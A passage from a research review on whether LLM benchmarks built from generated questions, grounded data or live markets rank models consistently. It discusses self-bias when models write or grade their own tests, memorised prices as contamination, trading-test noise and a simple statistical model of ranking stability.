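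They also asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare human and generated questions. The researchers preferred the generated question slightly more often, on both tests. An expert review of this kind would therefore have passed the generated questions, but it would have missed the change in difficulty:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
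| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (the writer) | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

The CondaQA figures are the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for all four passages. The DROP figures are scores out of 100 for how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

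On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The gap between the best and worst models shrank by about a third.

On CondaQA, Llama fell from first to last. The three OpenAI models gained 6 to 11 points and took the top three places, while the other two models' scores fell. An OpenAI model wrote the questions, so they might favour OpenAI models. The evidence for this is weak. With only 44 generated sets of passages, each score has a margin of error of about 15 points, and Llama gained more than any other model on DROP. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions can't yet replace human ones, even for ranking models. Their results justify caution, but five models and so few questions can't show how often generated questions change rankings.

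Easy questions make a ranking noisier even when they favour neither model. Suppose model A answers 80% of hard questions correctly and model B answers 60%. On a test of 100 hard questions, A would tie or lose to B about 0.1% of the time. If 75 of the 100 questions are instead so easy that both models always get them right, only the other 25 can separate the models. The expected gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and A ties or loses about 8% of the time.

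Gill and colleagues suspect that breaking the task into steps, each with its own check, made the generated questions more valid but also easier. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested how well models mark mathematical proofs. Their agreement with the reference marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.07 lower on human-annotated proofs than on synthetic ones. Results on the two sets correlated at 0.89. The one clear exception was a DeepSeek model that did much worse on the synthetic proofs.

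### Questions drawn from documents

A model that writes questions from memory can only test what it learned in training. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, give the question-writing model a source document so that it can write questions it could not answer unaided. The tested models don't see this document. Their program splits the document into sections, and the question-writing model lists the topics in each section that would make difficult questions. For each topic, the model then writes one question, the correct answer and a justification. The justification is meant to discourage the model from writing wrong answers and does not appear in the test.

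Majurski and Matuszek checked the method on 12 existing datasets that pair passages with human questions. They took 100 passages from each, had various models write new questions about them, and ranked the same 13 models on both sets. These are some of the results:

| Who wrote the questions | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Score correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
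| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Five models, pooled | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The scores were therefore almost no help in predicting how well a model would do on the human-written questions, yet the two rankings still correlated at ρ = 0.75. The 13 models range from ones with three billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and including the weakest ones inflates the rank correlation.

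Majurski and Matuszek blame the length of the questions. The writers added details to make each question understandable without its passage, and GPT-4.1 mini added many. A long question can help the tested model recall relevant facts or narrow down the answer. In CondaQA, however, the generated questions were easier than the human ones despite being shorter, so length alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

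For multiple-choice questions, pooling the questions written by five models gave results closer to those from human questions, in both rank and score, than using any single model's questions except Llama 4 Maverick's. A tester without human questions can't know in advance which model is best, so a pool is the safer choice. Pooling helped less with open-ended questions, where three of the single models produced rankings closer to the human one than the pool did.

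Maverick's lead may be partly due to its role in writing the tests. Many of the human-written questions made no sense without the passage, such as one asking only what day "the game" took place. Maverick rewrote them and supplied the incorrect options for the multiple-choice versions, so it helped write both tests. Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

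In a harder trial, the researchers generated questions from six open textbooks to imitate parts of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. The two rankings had a ρ of 0.83, although the researchers had not matched the topics. They checked 120 of the questions by hand and found 111 correct. One faulty question asked for an equation with a certain property but gave only one answer, although many equations have that property.

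They also compared rankings from two research papers, each with its own generated questions. For open-ended questions, these rankings had a ρ of 0.97, compared with the pool's 0.61 with human questions. Generated suites can therefore agree closely with each other but less well with questions from people, and a tester who only compares generated suites could be badly misled.

### A yardstick from two human collections

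A correlation of 0.9 with human-written material is hard to judge without knowing how well two human-written collections agree with each other. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides this comparison for library cataloguing. Bommarito had 25 language models write 62,899 documents on assigned subjects, then ranked 24 embedding models by how well they sorted documents by subject. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. They don't write answers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

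| Collections compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Generated documents and old books from Project Gutenberg | 0.87 |
| Generated documents and library catalogue records | 0.77 |
| Old books and library catalogue records | 0.96 |

One human collection consists of book passages and the other of short catalogue entries, yet the model rankings they produce are more similar to each other than either is to the ranking from the generated documents. The 95% intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. When Bommarito ranked the models on three other tasks, including search, the rankings from the generated documents correlated with those from the human collections at ρ between 0.81 and 0.95.

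The scores themselves did not carry over. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the books and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that 19% of the generated documents named their own subject in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the book passages.

Bommarito then deleted these giveaway words, along with other words from each document's labels. Scores on the generated documents fell by about three points, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at ρ = 0.99. The giveaways had helped all the models about equally. Clues like these inflate scores without reordering models, but a generator that leaves out a whole type of hard question can change the ranking, because models that are good at that type get no credit for it.

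### Search settings and answer-writing models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* shows that the same generated questions can be good for one decision and bad for another. It covers systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model write an answer from the results. A company building such a system has to choose both the search settings and the model.

The study used four sets of about 100 human-written questions each. Two, SQuAD and ASQA, are public sets based on Wikipedia. The other two contain questions that users asked internal assistants at the software company Pega, one about a product called Launchpad and the other about sales. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions from a sample of the same documents.

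The first experiment kept the model fixed and compared four search settings, which passed on one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. Agreement between the human and generated rankings depended on how the researchers scored the answers:

| Measure | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| BLEU (matching words and phrases) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE (coverage of the reference answer's words) | 0.67 |
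| Similarity of meaning | 0.67 |
| Context precision (whether the search lists useful passages first) | 0.08 |

Four settings form six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that the two rankings agree on five of the six. The exception, context precision, shows that the top search result was usually enough to answer a generated question, which GPT-4o wrote from one document. Questions in most of the human sets often needed more than one passage.

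The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared models, and the rankings from human and GPT-4o questions often disagreed. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* offers two explanations. The first is that the human questions, apart from SQuAD's, were often broad or vague, such as how many state parks Virginia has, a number that has changed over the years. GPT-4o's questions were narrower, such as which award an actor won at a particular film festival. Vague questions allow many kinds of answer, and different models vary more in how they handle them than one model does under different search settings. The second explanation is that GPT-4o was also one of the models being ranked, so questions in its own style may have favoured it.

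The rankings also differed on measures that don't use the reference answer, so the questions alone were enough to change the order. But GPT-4o mini did the scoring for those measures and was also one of the models being ranked.

The experiments may have produced different results partly because they compared different things. Passing on more passages usually helped, so the search settings had a clear order that almost any set of questions would reveal. The models had no such order, and the study reports no noise ceiling for them. The Pega sets are also not entirely human work, because an expert produced their reference answers by editing what the company's AI assistants had written. Even so, these generated questions deserve less trust for choosing between models than for tuning a search engine.

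### How a model gains from its own test

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured favouritism directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded the translations. Each model came first on its own test, but at most one of them can be the best, so the wrong model came first on at least two of the tests.

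The researchers define self-bias as the difference between a model's average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other models' tests. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the others, an advantage of 0.55 places in a field of three. To separate writing from grading, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with an independent scoring program:

| Model | Advantage from writing the test | Advantage from writing and grading it |
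|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places | 0.26 places |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places | 0.29 places |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places | 0.55 places |

Most of GPT-4.1's advantage thus came from writing the texts, and most of Claude's from grading the translations.

Part of the advantage a model gets from writing the test seems to come from avoiding difficulty. When a model had to supply an English translation along with each text, its texts became easier to translate, and the average error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Each model also repeated its own phrases and patterns. In the extreme case, 22% of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than other models did.

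The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, at no more than 0.15 places for translation out of English. It should therefore be smaller for English business questions than for Bemba texts, although the topics and answers that models write can still favour those models.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that wrong answers contribute more than style to a model's advantage on tests it writes. They had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and compared each model's score with the average of a reference group. A model that was average on the human benchmark would appear about 10% above average on its own mathematics test and 6% on its own language test.

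They then isolated three causes. To measure the effect of style, they had a model rephrase questions written by people. To measure the effect of topics, they used the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini rephrase and answer them in place of people. To measure the effect of wrong answers, they had the model write the answer key for questions written by people.

| Cause | Share of the bias, mathematics | Share of the bias, language |
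|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 18% | 11% |
| Style of wording | 15% | 9% |

An error in the answer key helps the model that wrote it because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. A model that wrongly concludes that the price is back where it started will put this in the key and later get a point for the same answer. A better model that calculates the price is now 4% lower gets no point. Test suites that calculate their answers from a formula or database, such as TERMS-Bench, avoid this cause of bias.

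The human benchmarks are also an imperfect standard. Yuan and colleagues found that some models scored relatively poorly on generated tests, whichever model wrote them. They attribute this to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human-written questions.

### Remedies

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove each cause separately. Their method, Silencer, has the models share their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and correct their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. It then pools the questions and gives more weight to writers whose tests agree with the pool. Averaged over three subjects, the correlation between scores on the generated and human tests rose at each stage:

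| Stage | Average score correlation |
|---|---|
| One writer, no corrections | 0.71 |
| Shared topics, rephrasing and corrected keys | 0.74 |
| The same, pooled equally | 0.83 |
| The same, pooled with weights | 0.86 |

Pooling contributed more than all the other steps together. It also nearly eliminated the advantage a model gets from writing the test. In mathematics, that advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.02 with equal pooling and to 0.01 with weighted pooling. Adding more writers also helped. In one comparison, the correlation rose from 0.91 with three writers to 0.96 with seven. The full method uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

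Pooling works because the writers' different biases cancel out, so it can't remove a bias they share. If every writer avoids vague questions, the pool will contain few of them. A shared bias may explain why the pool's ρ was only 0.61 on Majurski and Matuszek's open-ended questions.

Another remedy is to generate more texts than necessary and keep the most varied. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 least repetitive of each model's 200 texts. Compared with selecting 50 at random, this reduced GPT-4.1's self-bias from 0.24 to 0.20 places and Gemini's from 0.21 to 0.17. These reductions are modest, and GPT-4.1's did not clearly persist when it also graded the translations. Xu and colleagues found generated tests more dependable when strong models ranked much weaker ones, because the differences in quality were larger than the bias.

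Using a more capable model to write the test may also help. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests that five models wrote for customer-service-style agents, and found that more capable models tend to write better and more complex tests. But a well-written test does not necessarily rank models correctly. In Majurski and Matuszek's comparison, questions written by GPT-4.1 ranked models less accurately than questions written by the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

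In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed the question-writing models the ranking they were supposed to reproduce. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each had up to 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for software repairs and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. They received the scores of seven models and records of those models' attempts, and could repeatedly test and revise their questions. The researchers then used the finished tests to rank those seven models and three new ones.

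The ten substitutes put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right order, with an average of 53%, hardly better than chance. Spearman's ρ ranged from −0.19 to 0.59, and six of the ten shrank the spread of scores to less than half the original. Some of this is noise, since each test had only 40 to 65 tasks. The substitutes also replaced long practical jobs with much shorter tasks, which is harder than imitating one set of exam questions with another.

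Feedback on known models could hide the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven models DeepSeek-V4-Pro had worked with, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. A company that tuned a generated suite until its rankings matched an existing leaderboard could make the same mistake, and would find out only when it used the suite to choose a newly released model.

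## Memorised prices, known outcomes and live markets

Real prices and sales records make a test more realistic, but they may be in the tested models' training data. Scores on a data-grounded suite can therefore reflect recall as well as skill. Recall can change the ranking, not just raise the scores, because some models have memorised much more than others.

### What models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They gave the model only a date and the name of a figure, such as the closing level of the S&P 500 share index, and asked for the value. Its answers were off by an average of 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.87% for later days.

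The model had memorised month-end share prices more accurately for large companies than for small ones. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, its error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. It may likewise have memorised the prices of famous products more accurately than those of obscure ones.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Under a standing instruction to use nothing from after 2010, GPT-4o still judged correctly in 98% of later quarters whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's forecasts of events before its training cutoff can't be used to measure its forecasting ability, because the model may remember the outcome, or may get it wrong by imitating a forecaster of the time.

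An older study shows how memory can distort a comparison between models. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 20 daily values of several financial series and asked for the next value. The training data of both models ended in 2021. These are the average errors for the NASDAQ share index:

| Forecaster | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65% | 1.35% |
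| GPT-4 | 0.07% | 1.30% |
| Repeating the previous day's value | not reported | 1.20% |

GPT-4 looks like a far better forecaster than GPT-3.5 on the 2020 data, but on the 2022 data the two are almost equal, and both do worse than a forecast that repeats the previous day's value.

Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect with a well-known table of Titanic passengers, where the task is to predict who survived. When they altered a few digits and disguised the names, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% and GPT-3.5's from 81% to 78%. The gap between the models shrank from 15 points to 4. Similar changes made no clear difference on tables that were not freely available when the models were trained.

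Newer models also differ in how much they remember. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked four models how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between their answers and the actual moves was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. Yet Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the stocks' real names, so a model does not necessarily use the outcomes it remembers.

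### When a remembered price helps in bargaining

Memory matters less if the prompt already contains the useful fact. Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated their S&P 500 test with the previous two days' closing levels in the prompt:

| GPT-4o on the S&P 500 | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, no recent levels shown | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Average error, two recent levels shown | 0.50% | 0.64% |
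| Direction of the move correct, two recent levels shown | 81% | 54% |

When the prompt included recent index levels, memory hardly improved estimates of the index's level, but it still helped a lot in predicting the direction of the next move. Memory is therefore a much bigger problem for trading tests, which require predicting where a price is going, than for bargaining tests that show a market price. A buyer haggling over headphones needs to know roughly what they cost, and the market price already provides that.

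The Amazon version of TERMS-Bench shows a market price, but its limits are drawn at random, so no model can have memorised them. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in ranking there, such as GLM 5.1's fall.

Other ways of setting the limits let a model gain more from remembering prices. Xia and colleagues use the lowest recorded price as the seller's limit. If a test didn't show this price, a buyer that remembered it could try to capture almost the whole zone. Under the rule of Bergemann and colleagues, remembering that price would only narrow the seller's limit to a range, such as $105 to $157 for the artificial Christmas tree.

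Nobody appears to have tested whether models remember Amazon prices. They may, since the prices were public and the catalogue dates from November 2023, probably before the training cutoffs of most models tested in 2026. A researcher could test this directly with little effort by asking each model for the products' lowest and average prices, then checking whether the models with the best recall gain the most when the bargaining prompt omits those prices.

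Using memorised prices can be legitimate, because a real buyer also benefits from knowing what an espresso machine usually costs. But testing a model on 2023 prices from its training data may not show how well it will bargain over later prices that weren't in that data.

### Disguising the records

One remedy is to hide names and rescale numbers, as Siddiqui and Perera did with their descriptions of real organisations. In a bargaining test, multiplying every price by the same hidden factor leaves each side's share of the bargaining zone unchanged. But if headphones that usually cost $100 appear at $60, a model that has memorised their price might treat the prompt as unreliable and bargain badly. The tester would have to disguise the product too, and the model then couldn't use what it knows about the product. Letting the model use that knowledge is one reason to test with real products.

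Text is also hard to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of statements from large companies overall, and 31% from small ones.

Numbers are easier to disguise. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-Fin, a benchmark in which models trade Chinese shares using only price and volume data, with false stock names and no calendar dates. They asked ten models to identify the stocks and dates from this data. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses about 10% of the time, and no model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

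Disguising the stocks changed how one model explained its trades. With real names, it recommended a company as a "liquor leader", a fact that wasn't in the data it received. It cited only price trends and risk when the names were false. Its median return barely changed, from −2.1% to −1.8%. Zhu and colleagues ran only this model under both conditions, so their results can't show whether disguising stocks changes how models rank.

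### New data and private records

A more reliable remedy is to use events from after every tested model's cutoff. Scores often fall when testers do this. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in a study called *Profit Mirage*, trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's real-time inflation forecasts were largely inaccurate, even though its simulated forecasts of the past were about as good as those from standard methods. These results do not show that the order of models changes.

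*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the period from March to June 2025 because it came after the training cutoffs of the leading models of the time. Four of the six models in Wang's study have later cutoffs, so they may have seen prices from that period in training. Each new model added to a comparison can shorten the period that falls after every model's cutoff.

Private records can be used in tests for longer before models memorise them. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had memorised rows from a credit dataset that people could download only after registering. Outsiders find it harder to check results from private records, though, as with RehearsalBench.

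A test that replays real events can also reveal the future by mistake. Wang tried a simple rule of buying a stock after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because news published in the evening could be used to trade at that day's 4 p.m. closing price. With exact publication times and trades made at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

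### Fifty days of live trading

In a live market, neither the model nor the tester can know the outcome. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models divided their money among 15 US stocks and funds, and separately among ten yes-or-no questions on the betting site Polymarket, such as whether there would be a US recession that year.

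The models' returns bore little relation to their LMArena scores. Spearman's ρ was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.39 to 0.47 and −0.71 to 0.08, so the Polymarket result is only weak evidence that models with higher LMArena scores earn lower returns.

The models also ranked very differently in the two live markets, with a ρ of only 0.17 between returns. GPT-4.1 came first in stocks, with a gain of 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came first on Polymarket, with a gain of 21%, but tenth in stocks.

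Fifty days provide much less evidence than the number suggests. The stock portfolios had an average volatility of about 10.5% a year. With 252 trading days in a year, the standard deviation of a 50-day return is:

10.5% × √(50 / 252) = 4.7%

Much of this luck is shared, because all the models choose from the same 15 assets. Suppose that any two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.9. The part they don't share then has a standard deviation of 4.7 × √(1 − 0.9), or 1.5 points, and the best and worst of 21 equally skilled models would typically finish about 5.6 points apart. With a correlation of 0.95, the gap would be about 4.0 points. The actual gap was 4.5 points, so the whole stock ranking could be due to luck.

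A model often holds similar positions from one day to the next, so 50 days are not equivalent to 50 independent decisions. When Yu and colleagues recalculated the stock returns using each portfolio from two days earlier, the average return changed by only 0.03 points. A single bet on technology shares can therefore affect a model's result for weeks.

### The same models in rising and falling markets

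Unlike a live test, a replay can be repeated. Wang ran six models through recorded US markets from 2020, 2022 and 2026, and some runs differed only in their random seed. Two such runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. If returns follow a bell curve, separating two models whose true averages are 3 points apart would take about 18 runs of each, and the result would still apply only to that one period.

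The choice of period matters a great deal. These are the average returns when Wang hid the stocks' names and dates:

| Model | 2026, market up 12.1% | 2022, market down 18.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% |

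The two rankings are essentially unrelated (ρ = −0.09). Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from fifth to first in the falling market, where its portfolio hardly moved with share prices. A cautious model looks better when prices fall than when they rise, whether or not it can pick stocks. Across 91 runs, Wang found no statistically significant return beyond what the agents' exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. The three Claude models had only one run each per period, so their exact places are uncertain.

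StockBench shows a similar reversal. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranked last from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and first from May to August, when the market rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that some models suit particular market conditions. But some of GPT-OSS-120B's rise in rank could be noise. In a separate test on the same 20 stocks, its returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs, while the best and worst of the 13 models in the main ranking were only 5.3 points apart.

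The software around the model can also affect results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that results varied more with the design than with the underlying model.

Longer replays reduce the noise, but the ranking can still depend on the measure. Zhu and colleagues ran ten models through 548 trading days and split their returns into the part from picking individual stocks and the part from the market and investment styles. The rankings by total return and by stock-picking have a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.83, though Zhu and colleagues say they diverge sharply. Part of the difference arises because they used the median run for total return and the average run for stock-picking. With averages for both, ρ is 0.95, although first place still changes from Qwen 3.6 Plus to Claude Opus 4.7.

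Seven of these models also bargained over Amazon products in TERMS-Bench, and their ranking there has almost no correlation with their ranking by total return in KTD-Fin (ρ = −0.04). Qwen 3.6 Plus came last of the seven at bargaining and first at trading. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a stock-trading leaderboard's use of real prices is little reason to rely on it when choosing a model to negotiate with suppliers.

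## Why an order holds or breaks

In the comparisons so far, scores and rankings often changed independently. Inventory management methods scored far lower on H&M's sales than on invented demand, yet their order hardly changed. In bargaining, the average score fell by only three points when the prices came from Amazon, but GLM 5.1 dropped from second place to fifth. A simple model of a score shows how both can happen.

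### Four parts of a score

As an illustration, suppose a model's score on a suite has four parts:

score = suite level + suite scale × ability + interaction + noise

A suite's level shifts every model's score by the same amount, and is low if the suite is hard for all of them. Its scale stretches or shrinks the gaps between models. Ability is a model's general strength at the task, which stays the same across suites. The model-by-suite interaction is the amount a model gains or loses depending on how well a particular suite suits it. Noise is chance variation, mostly from which scenarios the tester drew.

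Two models with abilities of 0.70 and 0.60 score 70% and 60% on a suite with a level of 0 and a scale of 1. On a suite with a level of −0.10 and a scale of 0.8, they score 46% and 38%. Both scores fall by more than 20 points, but the better model is still ahead. No level or positive scale can reverse the order, because each applies equally to both models. Interaction can reverse it, for example if the second suite is also a poor fit for the better model and lowers its score by another 10 points, to 36%.

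Neither a large drop in scores on real data nor a stable average is evidence of whether the ranking has changed.

### The spread of the field

How often interaction and noise reorder the models depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose two suites have the same scale, and that a model's interaction with one suite is unrelated to its interaction with the other. The suites then have only ability in common, so the expected correlation between their scores is:

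correlation = ability² / (ability² + interaction² + noise²)

Each term is a squared standard deviation across models. If the ability spread is 0.10, the interaction spread is 0.03 and the noise is 0.008 (about the noise in TERMS-Bench's invented suite), the correlation is 0.0100 / 0.01096, or 0.91. For similar frontier models with an ability spread of only 0.03, and with the same interaction spread and noise, the correlation is 0.48.

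| | Varied field | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability spread | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Correlation between the two suites | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Pairs of models that swap order | 13% | 34% |
| Correlation between two samples of one suite | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The share of swapped pairs assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The suites are the same in both columns, so the same two suites can look almost interchangeable in a study of varied models and barely related in a study of the leading ones. Adding scenarios would not help much, because even with no noise, the correlation for the similar models would rise only from 0.48 to 0.50.

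In TERMS-Bench, leaving out GPT-4o-mini alone lowers the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores on invented and Amazon prices from 0.96 to 0.76.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, estimated the spreads from real scores. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages, and fitted a model with separate terms for the model, the benchmark, the language and their combinations:

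| Spread of scores | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General differences between models | 0.149 | 0.057 |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 0.061 | 0.119 |

If we ignore the other terms, the formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.86 between two understanding benchmarks and 0.19 between two reasoning benchmarks. A model that did well on one understanding benchmark usually did well on another, but a good result on one kind of reasoning did little to predict results on another. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven models. The reasoning benchmarks also range from school mathematics to everyday common sense, so two bargaining suites with the same rules should have a smaller interaction than the reasoning benchmarks do.

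*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about spread. The researchers trained text classifiers in one domain, had other models predict how often the classifiers would be wrong in other domains, and ranked the domains by predicted accuracy. For tweets from 15 US cities, where the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.028, Gemma 3 12B's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true one. For reviews from 15 Amazon product categories, where the standard deviation was 0.015, the correlation was −0.02. Most other predictors' correlations also fell to around zero, although two still reached 0.35 and 0.39.

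The tweets and reviews differ in more than the spread of accuracies, but Rammouz and colleagues also widened the gaps artificially by adding errors, and the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. They ranked domains for a given classifier, not models, so their result applies to model rankings by analogy. In both cases, an error of one point matters more when the true values are closer together.

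Scores are often closest together in the middle of a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests how prompt wording affects 15 models. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Yet rankings from different prompts had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.68, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a mid-range model several places.

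### Sources of interaction

Real data can require skills that an invented suite doesn't test. A buyer bargaining over a real espresso machine, for example, may have to read a product description and judge whether a price history is relevant. Models differ in such skills even when their general ability is similar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict their scores on 38 benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimised their models for different things.

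Familiarity with a type of task can have a similar effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that *GSM8K* and *MathQA* ranked models differently, although both consist of math word problems. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to adapt every model to each task, the rankings agreed much better. Some of the original disagreement therefore reflected how well prepared each model was for each test rather than its mathematical ability.

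Helpful context also raises some models' scores more than others' if those models make better use of it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened with the reference price in TERMS-Bench. A model can also have an advantage if it has memorised a price that the suite leaves out, or if it generated the test questions.

Ceilings and floors work differently. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

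score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is the logistic function, as in TERMS-Bench's acceptance rule. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.51 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. With an illustrative slope of 3, the two would score 61% and 51% on a benchmark of difficulty 2.5, and 99.3% and 98.9% on a much easier one of difficulty 1.0. The curve always rises, so it can't reverse the order by itself. But on the easier benchmark the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than half a point, which noise or a slight interaction can easily reverse. The gap also shrinks on a benchmark that is too hard for both models, because both score near zero.

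Changes in wording can also bring strong and weak models closer together. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports how eight models answered rephrased questions from three benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, a weak model, rephrasing hard mathematics problems turned wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse (37.6% against 9.0%). Whenever a model had originally scored above 60%, the losses outweighed the gains. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has few wrong answers left to correct.

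The relative performance of models also varies from question to question, and rerunning the same questions can't show how much this matters. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeated runs on the same questions accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in results across models. Most of the remaining explained variation came from question difficulty and from the interactions of models with benchmarks and questions. A tester who reruns the same scenarios may therefore see a stable ranking that would not hold on new ones.

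### The same scenarios in a different mix

Two suites can contain exactly the same kinds of scenario and still rank models differently because the kinds occur with different frequency. Suppose a bargaining suite has only two kinds of scenario, with wide and narrow bargaining zones, and two models score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wide zone | 80% | 70% |
| Narrow zone | 40% | 55% |
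| Invented suite, 80% wide | 72% | 67% |
| Data-grounded suite, 30% wide | 52% | 59.5% |

A wins on the invented suite and B wins on the data-grounded one, although each model bargains the same way in a given kind of scenario in both suites. The two models tie when 60% of the zones are wide. A tester who knows each model's score on each kind of scenario can work out the winner for a new mix without running another negotiation. If A were better in both kinds of scenario, it would win with any mix.

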